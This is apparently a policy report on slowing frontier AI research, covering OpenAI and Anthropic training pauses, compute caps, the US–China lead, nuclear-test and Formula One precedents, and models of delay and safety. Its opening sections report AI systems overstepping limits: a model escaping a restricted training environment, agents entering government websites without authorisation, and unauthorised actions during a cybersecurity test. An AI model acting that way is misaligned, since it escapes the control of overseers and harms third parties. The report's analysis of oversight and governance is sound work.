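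OpenAI's second pause was shorter than its first but broader. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the decision to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the pause was the company's second in three months.

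During the eleven-day pause, OpenAI could still work on less capable models. The pause's known effects are on products and procedures, and they don't show how much research the company lost. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. When frontier training resumed, it ran without live internet access.

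### Anthropic's two delays

Anthropic's first slowdown also followed incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters, and since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

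The second delay was a precaution. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Research and development continued, so staff could still run experiments and improve existing models.

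Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The evaluators METR has placed inside the company could help settle the question by comparing the new schedule with the old one.

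### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that the company keeps learning while the run waits. If training methods double in efficiency every four and a half months, as Chan and colleagues assumed, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 24 per cent more out of the same amount of computing. If AI has since doubled that pace, the gain is about 50 per cent. The January model will finish later than the November one would have, but it should also be better. Chips reserved for the run can be used in the meantime for experiments or further training of the current model, among other work.

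Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks between the model's original and actual finishing dates. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the best model otherwise available, the company loses 6 per cent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. If it would make research 50 per cent faster, the company loses 21 days' work at the old pace, which would take two weeks to make up at the new one.

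The lower figure is more plausible for a single model, because on METR's numbers all of Anthropic's AI assistance had raised its pace by nearly 60 per cent. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a third as long as the training delay, but Lifland expects it to gain more time if the company keeps to it, because it applies to every new frontier model.

The estimate would be badly wrong if a dangerous capability could appear only in a larger pretrained model. Extra work on the existing model couldn't produce it early, so the delay would be close to the full six weeks. Most capabilities seem unlikely to require a larger model, since companies now get much of their progress from further training after pretraining.

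Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. But a delay that sets research back only two or three days shortens a research lead by only that much. Both views can be right if Amodei is measuring when customers get the next model and Lifland is measuring progress towards dangerous capabilities. In that case, Anthropic may be accepting a large commercial setback to delay the danger only slightly.

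The delay could still reduce risk because Anthropic has made the start of the run conditional on better security and alignment, which gives the people responsible for both a deadline. If the company keeps to the condition, this could matter more than the length of the delay.

### Who pays for restraint

A company that slows down alone takes on all of the disadvantage, while its competitors share the benefit of lower risk. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to show that they take safety seriously without falling so far behind that customers leave for a more capable model. In August Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Siddiqui reports that by September Altman was telling staff about a possible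 joint pause with rivals, which the companies might find hard to agree on.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if a less careful rival does. If the rival would take Anthropic's place, Anthropic would do better to keep going while asking for a rule that slows everyone.

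The argument depends on the company being safer than its rivals, which each company can believe about itself. It also assumes that the rivals would go just as fast whether or not Anthropic raced them. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. If so, the 80 per cent is too high, because it leaves out the risk from rivals that Anthropic has sped up.

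A short pause may cost companies less than they fear. In September OpenAI had so little spare computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position can use some of the chips freed from training to serve paying customers. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, because investors may have been reacting to something else, but they clearly did not treat the delay as a disaster.

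Restraint can also help a company recruit. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Competition for recruits therefore gives rivals a reason to copy easy precautions, but is less likely to make them copy one that sets them back by months.

A rule that binds every leading company shifts more of the burden of slowing down from the companies to the public. If all the companies lose three months, their order stays roughly the same, and customers can't leave for a company that ignored the rule. Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. The public, however, would wait longer for useful AI. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later,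 takes this delay seriously.

Even a shared rule affects some companies more than others. A waiting period hurts a company more if its newest model is a large improvement than if its models improve slowly. A cap on the share of computing used for research most restricts the company that had been using the largest share. The leading company therefore has some reason to resist a rule that the companies behind it would welcome.

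Companies cannot easily write such a rule themselves, because competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

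Outside risk assessments could make it easier for companies to cooperate without a law. The AI Futures Project suggests that once every company trusts the same assessments, each could reduce its risk a little and see whether the others followed. The group calls this very fragile, because if one company returned to full speed, the others could start racing again too.

### When the rule covers only the largest companies

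California's SB 27 would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Researchers who dislike the limits could move to an exempt company or start one, and investors could follow them.

Whether an exempt company could overtake a large one depends on how tight the limit is. In Larsen and Dean's example, the leader uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research. If it had to cut this to 15 per cent, it would keep 23 per cent of its former research compute, and an exempt company with equally good methods and staff would need more than that to move faster. Under a 5 per cent cap, the exempt company would need only a little more than about 8 per cent of the leader's former research compute.

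If the leader used to spend $20 billion a year on research, those shares would cost about $4.7 billion and $1.6 billion. Both are above the $1 billion threshold, so an exempt company would become subject to the rule before it caught up. If the leader had spent $10 billion, 8 per cent would cost about $800 million, and a company could overtake the leader under the tighter cap while still exempt. A legislature that tightens the cap should therefore consider lowering the spending threshold too.

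A small company that finds better methods could overtake larger ones with less computing power. Ideas that work on small models depend less on research compute and are the easiest to move to a company below the bill's threshold. The work might then be harder to oversee, since an exempt company would not have to publish the bill's monthly reports and might have fewer people working on security. This is a drawback of the threshold, but large training runs would mostly stay with the companies that have the chips for them.

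Large companies would keep some of the displaced work in-house but redirect it to other purposes. Fist and Khan argue that innovation as a whole need not slow down if companies turn to applied tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and to defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Companies will make this change more willingly if the new work earns money.

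### How long the US lead would last

American companies also have competitors that American law can't bind. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in raw capability by about four to eight months. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and by using methods that American researchers discovered. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less to learn from.

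These estimates imply how much of China's pace depends on the United States. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries now progress at the same rate. If China would need twelve months to close that gap on its own, it would be moving at half its present pace. If the gap were four or eight months and still took twelve months to close, China would be moving at a third or two thirds of its present pace.

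The table shows how long a six-month lead would last if the United States slowed down and China did not choose to. The last column assumes that half of China's pace rises and falls with America's.

| US pace | China's pace does not depend on the US | Half of China's pace depends on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Halted | 6 months | 12 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarter speed | 24 months | 48 months |

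In each row of the last column, the United States has lost twelve months of progress by the time China catches up, and in the middle column it has lost six. The size of the lead therefore determines how much progress the country can give up before China catches up, whether it does so quickly by halting or slowly by easing off. The AI Futures Project similarly concludes that the United States can gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone.

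Anthropic's training delay would use almost none of this budget. On Lifland's estimates, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use about four months of it by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The 15 per cent cap that Larsen and Dean propose would use all of it.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a hostile state's hackers, so if the companies raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down while they improved their security, the United States could have a larger lead when it mattered. Anthropic used its six weeks to protect its model weights, which fits this reasoning.

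But better protection against distillation would also weaken the claim that slowing the leader slows its followers. RogerDearnaley believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If that is right, the American lead is growing, but more of the progress Chinese companies still make comes from their own work, so an American slowdown would affect it less.

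### The case against slowing down first

Amodei supports pacing but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Losing the lead is most dangerous if AI speeds up its own development. In the accelerating case of the earlier growth equation, software becomes about 2.7 times as good in the first six months and about 50 times as good in the last six. A country that fell six months behind near the end could face an opponent with an overwhelming advantage.

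The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This would require good information about unreleased Chinese models and enough time to respond. If the next large training run took three months, it would use up half of a six-month lead, so the government would have to act well before China caught up. A slowdown is safer in this respect if it keeps research teams and chips ready instead of dispersing them.

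Fist and Khan want the government to extend the US lead so that it has more time to manage the risks of automated research. A reader objected that this would mean continuing to accelerate the work that pacing is supposed to slow. The United States can extend its lead and still pace its own research if it slows China. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. But keeping chips from China could also make it less willing to cooperate on safety.

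Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he sees a year of American restraint as mainly useful for negotiating. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

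China might also slow down without a treaty, because its government has its own reasons to want AI development to be safe. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A formal agreement such as the one Scher and colleagues propose could gain years or decades, since neither country would have to use up its lead to slow down. It would also create a new danger, because countries could keep accumulating chips they weren't allowed to use for research, then put them all to work at once if the agreement collapsed.

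## What limits on testing did in nuclear weapons and Formula One

No limit on AI research has been in force long enough to show how well it works. But governments have restricted nuclear weapons tests for half a century, and the governing body of motor racing limits the experiments Formula One teams can run to improve their cars. Both restrict the cycle of building, testing and changing a design. Scher cites agreements to stop some kinds of nuclear testing as one precedent for an AI treaty.

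### From a size limit to a test ban

A nuclear weapon uses ordinary explosives to compress a core of plutonium or uranium until it undergoes a runaway chain reaction. For decades, the surest way to find out how a new design behaved was to detonate one. A test showed whether the weapon released the expected energy, and whether an accident that detonated the explosives at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) notes that nuclear powers have usually run several tests to gain confidence in a new type of weapon.

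The United States has conducted 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union conducted 715, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. France follows with 210, then Britain and China with 45 each. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Testing Chronology* breaks the figures down by decade:

| Tests | 1950s | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 188 | 428 | 232 | 155 | 21 |
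| Soviet Union/Russia | 82 | 232 | 227 | 172 | 1 |

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. They still carried out 327 tests in the 1980s, or about one every eleven days. The treaty limited the size of each experiment but not the pace of research. A ceiling on the largest AI training run would similarly limit size but not pace.

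The limit was also hard to check. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* says that under President Reagan the treaty was stuck in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The size of a distant explosion is hard to measure because the ground affects the seismic signal. The National Research Council estimates that a test in a geologically active region can produce the same signal as one a quarter of its size in stable rock. With a total ban, inspectors only have to establish that a nuclear explosion took place.

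The United States last tested a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992, the year Congress imposed a moratorium. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it has never come into force because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification. Countries have mostly kept to it anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, but eleven months later it had not.

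### Which tests a monitor can detect

The treaty's organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. In 2012 the National Research Council estimated that the network's main seismic stations had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in hard rock across much of Asia, Europe and North Africa. A country that wanted a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice would have to keep each test below about 35 tons. Even then, it would have a 73 per cent chance of hiding three tests in a row and a 35 per cent chance of hiding ten.

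A country can muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966 the United States exploded a 380-ton device in a salt cavity left by an earlier test, and the seismic waves matched those of an explosion of about 5 tons. Bigger cavities are harder to build, and the council did not think a country could reliably hide tests above about one kiloton. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a US experiment meant to help recognise the muffled tests that China allegedly conducts.

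Tests with yields below about one ton of TNT would probably go undetected, and countries have disagreed about whether they count as nuclear tests. During a moratorium from 1958 to 1961, US laboratories ran 46 experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. President Eisenhower ruled that these were not weapons tests. The Soviet Union ran about 90 small experiments up to 1990, and a former Russian minister classed anything below a ton as laboratory work. The 1996 treaty gives no technical definition of a nuclear explosion. The US State Department holds that all the negotiating parties understood it to ban any nuclear yield, but some experts doubt that Russia applies it that way.

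This gap has mattered less than it might have, because the council could not identify any significant advantage a country would gain from such small tests. Developing a new type of strategic weapon would take several tests of more than a kiloton each, which monitors would probably detect.

### Known designs and new ones

The treaty allows computer modelling and many laboratory experiments. In a subcritical experiment, for example, scientists compress plutonium with explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. US laboratories have relied on such methods since 1992. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that its El Capitan supercomputer can run 3,000 standard three-dimensional simulations a day, more than the number of nuclear tests in history.

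These simulations still depend on the old tests. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), experimenters use data from past underground tests, along with new results, to check the computer codes. The work is also expensive. Williams (2026), testifying to Congress for the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities, a sum that covers production and much else as well as substitutes for testing.

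The substitutes have worked well for maintaining weapons. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), the 2012 study concluded that the United States was better able than ever before to keep its weapons safe and effective without tests. Livermore now expects to certify the W87-1, a warhead with all new parts and some new materials, without exploding one.

The National Research Council concluded that under a test ban, countries can have confidence in a new weapon only if its design is within the range of those they have already tested. France prepared for this in 1995, shortly before signing the treaty, by using its last series of tests to validate a "robust" warhead concept, because it could not be sure of making exact copies of its existing warheads later. It then dismantled its test site.

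The ban was only one reason new designs became rare. While it was still testing, the United States explored several advanced concepts but never built them, mainly because the armed forces had not asked for them. Demand for new designs fell after the Cold War anyway, so the record cannot show how much the ban alone held them back.

The ban has also done less to stop countries from gaining capabilities that others already had. The council thought that a country with enough plutonium or enriched uranium could build a simple weapon without testing, and India and Pakistan developed militarily significant weapons with only a few tests. Among the established powers, the ban favours those that tested most. Experts quoted in Losey (2025), *Experts*, opposed resuming US tests partly because other countries would then test too and could catch up on nuclear knowledge.

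### How Formula One rations experiments

Much of a Formula One car's speed depends on how air flows around it. Engineers test new shapes on scale models in wind tunnels or in computer simulations of the airflow. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), limits both. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026) divides the year into six periods of roughly two months and sets a testing allowance for each. The champions get 70 per cent of the standard amount, and each lower place in the championship adds five percentage points.

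| Allowance per period | Champions | Seventh place | Tenth or lower, or a new team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| New shapes simulated | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Computing, in millions of units | 4.2 | 6 | 6.9 |

The FIA measures computing by multiplying the number of processor cores by the hours they run and their clock speed in gigahertz. With 3-gigahertz processors, the standard allowance is two million core-hours, enough to run about 1,500 cores for eight weeks. A team that tested its full allowance of 2,000 shapes could use 1,000 core-hours on each. Using less computing per shape would not let the team test more shapes, because the FIA also limits their number.

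The FIA also banned wind-tunnel tests of the next generation of cars, due in 2026, from December 2023 until the start of 2025, as RaceFans' *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs* (2023) reports. A similar rule covered simulations. The Race's *How F1's aero development ban for 2026 cars will work* explains that the FIA wanted to stop teams from sacrificing a season to get a head start, as Haas and Sauber had done before the rule changes of 2022. The ban only postponed the choice, since each team then had to decide when in 2025 to stop developing its current car.

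### Measuring and auditing the allowance

The FIA can enforce these limits because it has defined an experiment precisely. A wind-tunnel run starts when the air speed rises above five metres a second and ends when it falls below that. The team may not alter the car's shape during the run. Any change of shape in a simulation counts as a new shape, and a simulation of two cars together counts as two. By contrast, simultaneous explosions count as one test under the 1974 nuclear treaty. NTI, a US non-profit, therefore counts the five devices India reportedly set off on two days in 1998 as two tests.

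Formula One teams may use only one wind tunnel a year and must name it in advance. They report their use within 14 days of each period's end, take a time-stamped picture of every run, and normally keep simulated shapes for two years. The FIA also sends independent inspectors. If an outside company tests a shape for its own purposes and later gives a team the results, the work counts towards the team's limit. A similar rule would close the start-up loophole in California's SB 27.

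The computing formula leaves teams little choice of method. They must declare their machines and may not list a processor below its standard speed to make their use look smaller. They still have a reason to pick processors that do more work per clock cycle, but any processor model they use must be available to every team. The FIA does not yet allow graphics chips for these simulations, but plans to allow them from 2028.

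A Formula One team that exceeds its allowance of wind-tunnel runs loses at least ten times the excess from later periods. If it makes 325 runs instead of 320, it may make no more than 270 in the next period. An AI regulator could use the same penalty, which would hurt a rich company more reliably than a fine. Under a 15 per cent cap on research compute, a company that used 16 per cent one month would be limited to 5 per cent the next.

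The limits do not cover some useful work. Teams may run uncounted simulations of shapes more than 30 months old to improve their methods, which makes each counted simulation more informative. The rules treat machine learning on simulation results as part of a regulated simulation, but the computing allowance appears to cover only solving the airflow equations. A team could therefore put more effort into learning from the results it already has.

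### Whether the teams converged

Formula One has used the sliding scale since 2021. RacingNews365 describes its purpose as gradually bringing the teams closer together, but it is hard to tell whether it has done so. McLaren won the championship in both 2024 and 2025, the second time with the smallest allowance, so the handicap does not quickly unseat a leader. The gap between McLaren and the other teams could still have narrowed.

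Even if the gap between teams had clearly narrowed, it would be hard to attribute that to the scale, because Formula One capped teams' spending in the same year and introduced new car designs the year after. The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* adds that a bigger allowance helps only if a team uses it well. The scheme is therefore better evidence that a regulator can count experiments and computing than that limiting them changes who wins.

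### What carries over to AI

Researchers in both fields had reason to switch to kinds of testing that the rules did not limit. Weapons laboratories replaced test explosions with simulations. The FIA limits wind tunnels and simulations together, so that teams cannot substitute one for the other. A cap on research compute that covers training, small experiments and AI agents would resemble the FIA's approach.

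Results obtained before a limit also stay useful after it begins, which gives people a reason to hurry. France's last test series and the early work by Haas and Sauber are examples. If SB 27's cap began on 1 April 2027, a company could run its most expensive experiments in March and spend the following months studying the results. This advantage would probably fade faster in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a warhead can stay in service for decades, while results from today's models may not hold for larger ones trained in new ways.

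The greatest difference is that an AI experiment can need very little computing. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days on one chip, more than twice the standard number of wind-tunnel runs for two months and almost as many as the total number of Soviet nuclear tests. Experiments this small are hard to see from outside and hard to count. A company could test several changes in one training run, or stop a run and restart it with new settings, and argue that it had done only one experiment. A regulator would do better to measure total computing, as the FIA does, although that is easier in racing, where teams run their simulations on declared machines of a uniform type.

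A country gains little from very small nuclear tests, but small AI experiments can be valuable, as Barnett's study of past innovations showed. An AI limit that didn't cover small experiments would therefore leave much of the important research unrestricted.

A sliding scale would have mixed effects in AI. If the leading company were limited to spending a smaller share of its computing power on research than its rivals, the rule would offset the advantage that a percentage cap gives to companies with the most chips. But closer competition, which is good for a sport, would leave the leader with less room to slow down for safety. The leader might also hide its best model to qualify for a larger allowance, whereas a racing team has to show its speed to score points.

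The reasons to comply also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. The nuclear powers could accept a test ban because they already had working weapons and could maintain them without tests. An AI company that stops improving its models may lose customers within months. But Scher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. Governments that believed this would have a strong reason to keep to a limit even if they could cheat, but many do not yet see AI as that dangerous.

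## Whether slower iteration makes AI safer

Limiting the speed of AI research is useful only if the models that companies eventually build are safer because of the delay. That is harder to achieve than the aim of a nuclear test ban, which succeeds if countries stop testing. People have to learn something in the extra time, and the benefit depends on whether they get that time while models are weak or once they are dangerous.

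### When delay adds danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month the model runs. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long the advance takes. Safety research reduces both. The rate at which catastrophe threatens each month is:

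hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability and dF/dt is how fast it rises. The function h gives the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.7.

If safety research produced no knowledge, S would never rise. Slowing down would then make catastrophe more likely, because a slower company would take the same steps and face the same step hazard, but would spend longer with each model and so face more state hazard.

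Gan's main scenario follows an example from the AI Futures Project, in which a company takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. If safety research were useless, limiting capabilities research to 7.7 per cent of computing power would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use models from 21 months earlier would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds more time in the later stages, when models are most dangerous. The case for a limit therefore depends on how much people would learn from safety research in the added time.

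### Why each generation needs time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, argues that at each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the AI they build next will not destroy humanity. If they run out of time at any stage, they fail. AI can do much of the safety research, which Carlsmith thinks is very important because human researchers are scarce and slow, but AI also needs time to do that research.

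Carlsmith therefore prefers repeated decisions to one long pause. At each new level of capability, a developer would go further only after meeting a safety standard, and the regulator would keep weighing the benefit of more delay against the harm. Requiring a standard as high as formal proof of safety could be a mistake, because in the meantime people would keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and civilisation would stay exposed to other threats such as engineered pandemics.

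By a rough calculation, delaying superintelligence for another year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. The calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

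The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is less favourable to delay. It counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average but might live 1,400 more if superintelligence goes well. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching at once would raise their life expectancy at any risk of universal death, x, below 97 per cent, because (1 − x) × 1,400 would exceed 40. When waiting is possible, the best delay is longest if the risk falls at a moderate rate, since a short wait is enough when it falls very quickly and people usually gain little by waiting when it hardly falls at all.

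Carlsmith considers it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, whose interests favour more caution. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a viewpoint that its author said on the forum LessWrong he would not endorse all things considered. Even from that viewpoint, in many of the paper's scenarios, the best choice is to pause for months or a few years once the most capable systems exist. The two philosophers disagree more about how long to delay than about whether to delay at all.

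The length of a delay also determines what people can do with it. Some researchers want to use a pause to raise human intelligence and then let the enhanced people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, far longer than the year or so that the limits now under discussion might gain. A delay that short has to improve safety through alignment research, much of it done by AI, and through better preparation by governments and companies.

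### Safety research uses the same loops

Alignment researchers also write code, train models and wait for results, so a limit on all AI research slows them too. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months. Its safety team needs 40 rounds of experiments to make each model safe but has time for only 30. If a rule doubles the interval between models without slowing the safety team, the team can complete 60 rounds. If the rule also halves the speed of safety experiments, the team still completes only 30 and understands each model no better than before.

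Limiting only capabilities research avoids slowing safety research, to the extent that regulators can tell the two apart. Carlsmith argues that any system of restraint should allow for automated alignment research, which needs computing power and access to sufficiently capable models.

Access to a new model may help safety researchers more than extra computing power. Bostrom expects them to learn fastest just after they get the system they are worried about, because they can then test it directly and use it in their own work. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before researchers have solved the easiest problems. A waiting period that exempts safety work suits this pattern, since the safety team can study a new model while other researchers wait for it. A research compute cap delays the model, so its main benefit to safety researchers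 is any computing power it frees for them.

Some learning also depends more on time than on experiments. People discover faults by watching a model in ordinary use, and outside overseers need months to understand a new danger. Gan assumes that half of safety knowledge comes this way at the usual level of effort, and that the rest has diminishing returns to computing power. Under these assumptions, increasing safety's share of computing power from 5 per cent to 100 per cent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. If they are roughly right, a company cannot make up for a short schedule just by giving its safety team more chips.

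### Small steps and large jumps

A company that releases many successive, slightly better models can learn from each one before building the next. If a rule allows fewer models, each may be a larger advance, so a fault that would have appeared in a weak model may first appear in a dangerous one.

Suppose that improving a model by one unit of capability carries a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that risk grows with the square of the step's size. Ten steps of one unit carry a total risk of about 5 per cent. Two steps of five units produce the same total improvement, but each carries a risk of 12.5 per cent, for a total of about 23 per cent. If risk grew only in proportion to the size of the step, as Gan assumes, the total risk would be about 5 per cent in both cases.

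Some limits slow AI research without making each step larger. A company with less research compute improves its models more slowly, so it can still release them in small steps, only further apart. Under a waiting period, it can still train and test intermediate versions. Large jumps are more likely if a rule stops training while researchers keep collecting ideas.

Economic theory offers some support for limiting the rate of progress directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires people to develop or use a technology further, from learning by waiting, in which the technology's effects become clearer with time. In the paper's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, nobody knows which at first, and a company cannot reverse an advance. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does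 if the technology is beneficial or suffer less if it is harmful.

The regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would advance the technology if it were in control. It then makes that pace the company's maximum and revises it as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the company secretly knows. A company that goes slower than the limit keeps open the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and that option also benefits society. Of the policies with this guarantee, the limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

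The theorem supports a limit that allows steady steps and changes with the evidence, rather than a fixed cap or a fixed wait. But it assumes that a regulator can measure a technology's level and work out its own best path, and it leaves out rival companies. Such a limit would still allow jumps. It applies to the level reached at each date, so a company that had stayed well below it could catch up all at once.

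### What happens when a limit ends

Chips and ideas can accumulate while a limit is in force. When it ends, a company could use them all at once and pass through the most dangerous levels of capability faster than it would have without the limit. The AI Futures Project compares unused computing power under an international agreement to "dry tinder". A company could also quickly switch computing power from serving customers to research.

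Better methods add to the problem. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on capabilities, but a fixed limit would still weaken. Bostrom adds that in an extreme case, a pause could last until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

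Rapid catching up after a pause can sometimes reduce risk, however. In Gan's scenario, a company pauses for twelve months at the start and then returns to full speed with the chips it gained during the pause. Even if safety research yields nothing in that time, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a fairly harmless model and then spends less time with dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance of catastrophe. But the result assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, and people who worry about accumulated computing power doubt this.

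Releasing the extra capacity gradually is safer. If a company's computing power quadruples during a year's pause, it can follow its original research schedule a year late with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of the original 50 per cent. The rest can go to safety and customers. Gradual release requires a rule that continues after the pause. If a new government repeals the law or an agreement collapses, nothing prevents a sudden rush, so a long, strict limit needs a more reliable plan for its end than a mild limit does.

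### Limiting what AI can do instead

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that regulators should worry less about how intelligent AI becomes than about what it can control. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, describes three ways an AI system can affect the world: it can discover something new, which takes intelligence, knowledge and control; follow a known procedure, which takes knowledge and control; or use power that people have already given it, which takes only control.

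Because limiting control narrows all three routes and limiting intelligence closes only the first, Luuk recommends giving AI systems as few permissions as possible, requiring separate human approvals for critical actions, and withholding dangerous knowledge from them.

A simulation supports part of the argument. An agent looks for useful ideas among many useless ones. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is:

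β + (1 − β) × r

When useful ideas are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 finds them almost nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. When half the ideas are useful, it is only 1.7 times as fast. Testing also takes time, however clever the agent is. In Luuk's simulation of physical experiments, where each test took 100 times as long as a digital one, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version. Compulsory approvals also reduced the better agent's advantage in the digital version, from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

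Luuk accepts that slow tests offer less protection in purely digital work, and AI research is mostly digital. A drug company may have to wait months for a trial, but Karpathy's agent tested a change to a model in five minutes. An artificial delay could therefore add the most protection in the generation loop, where physical delays offer the least.

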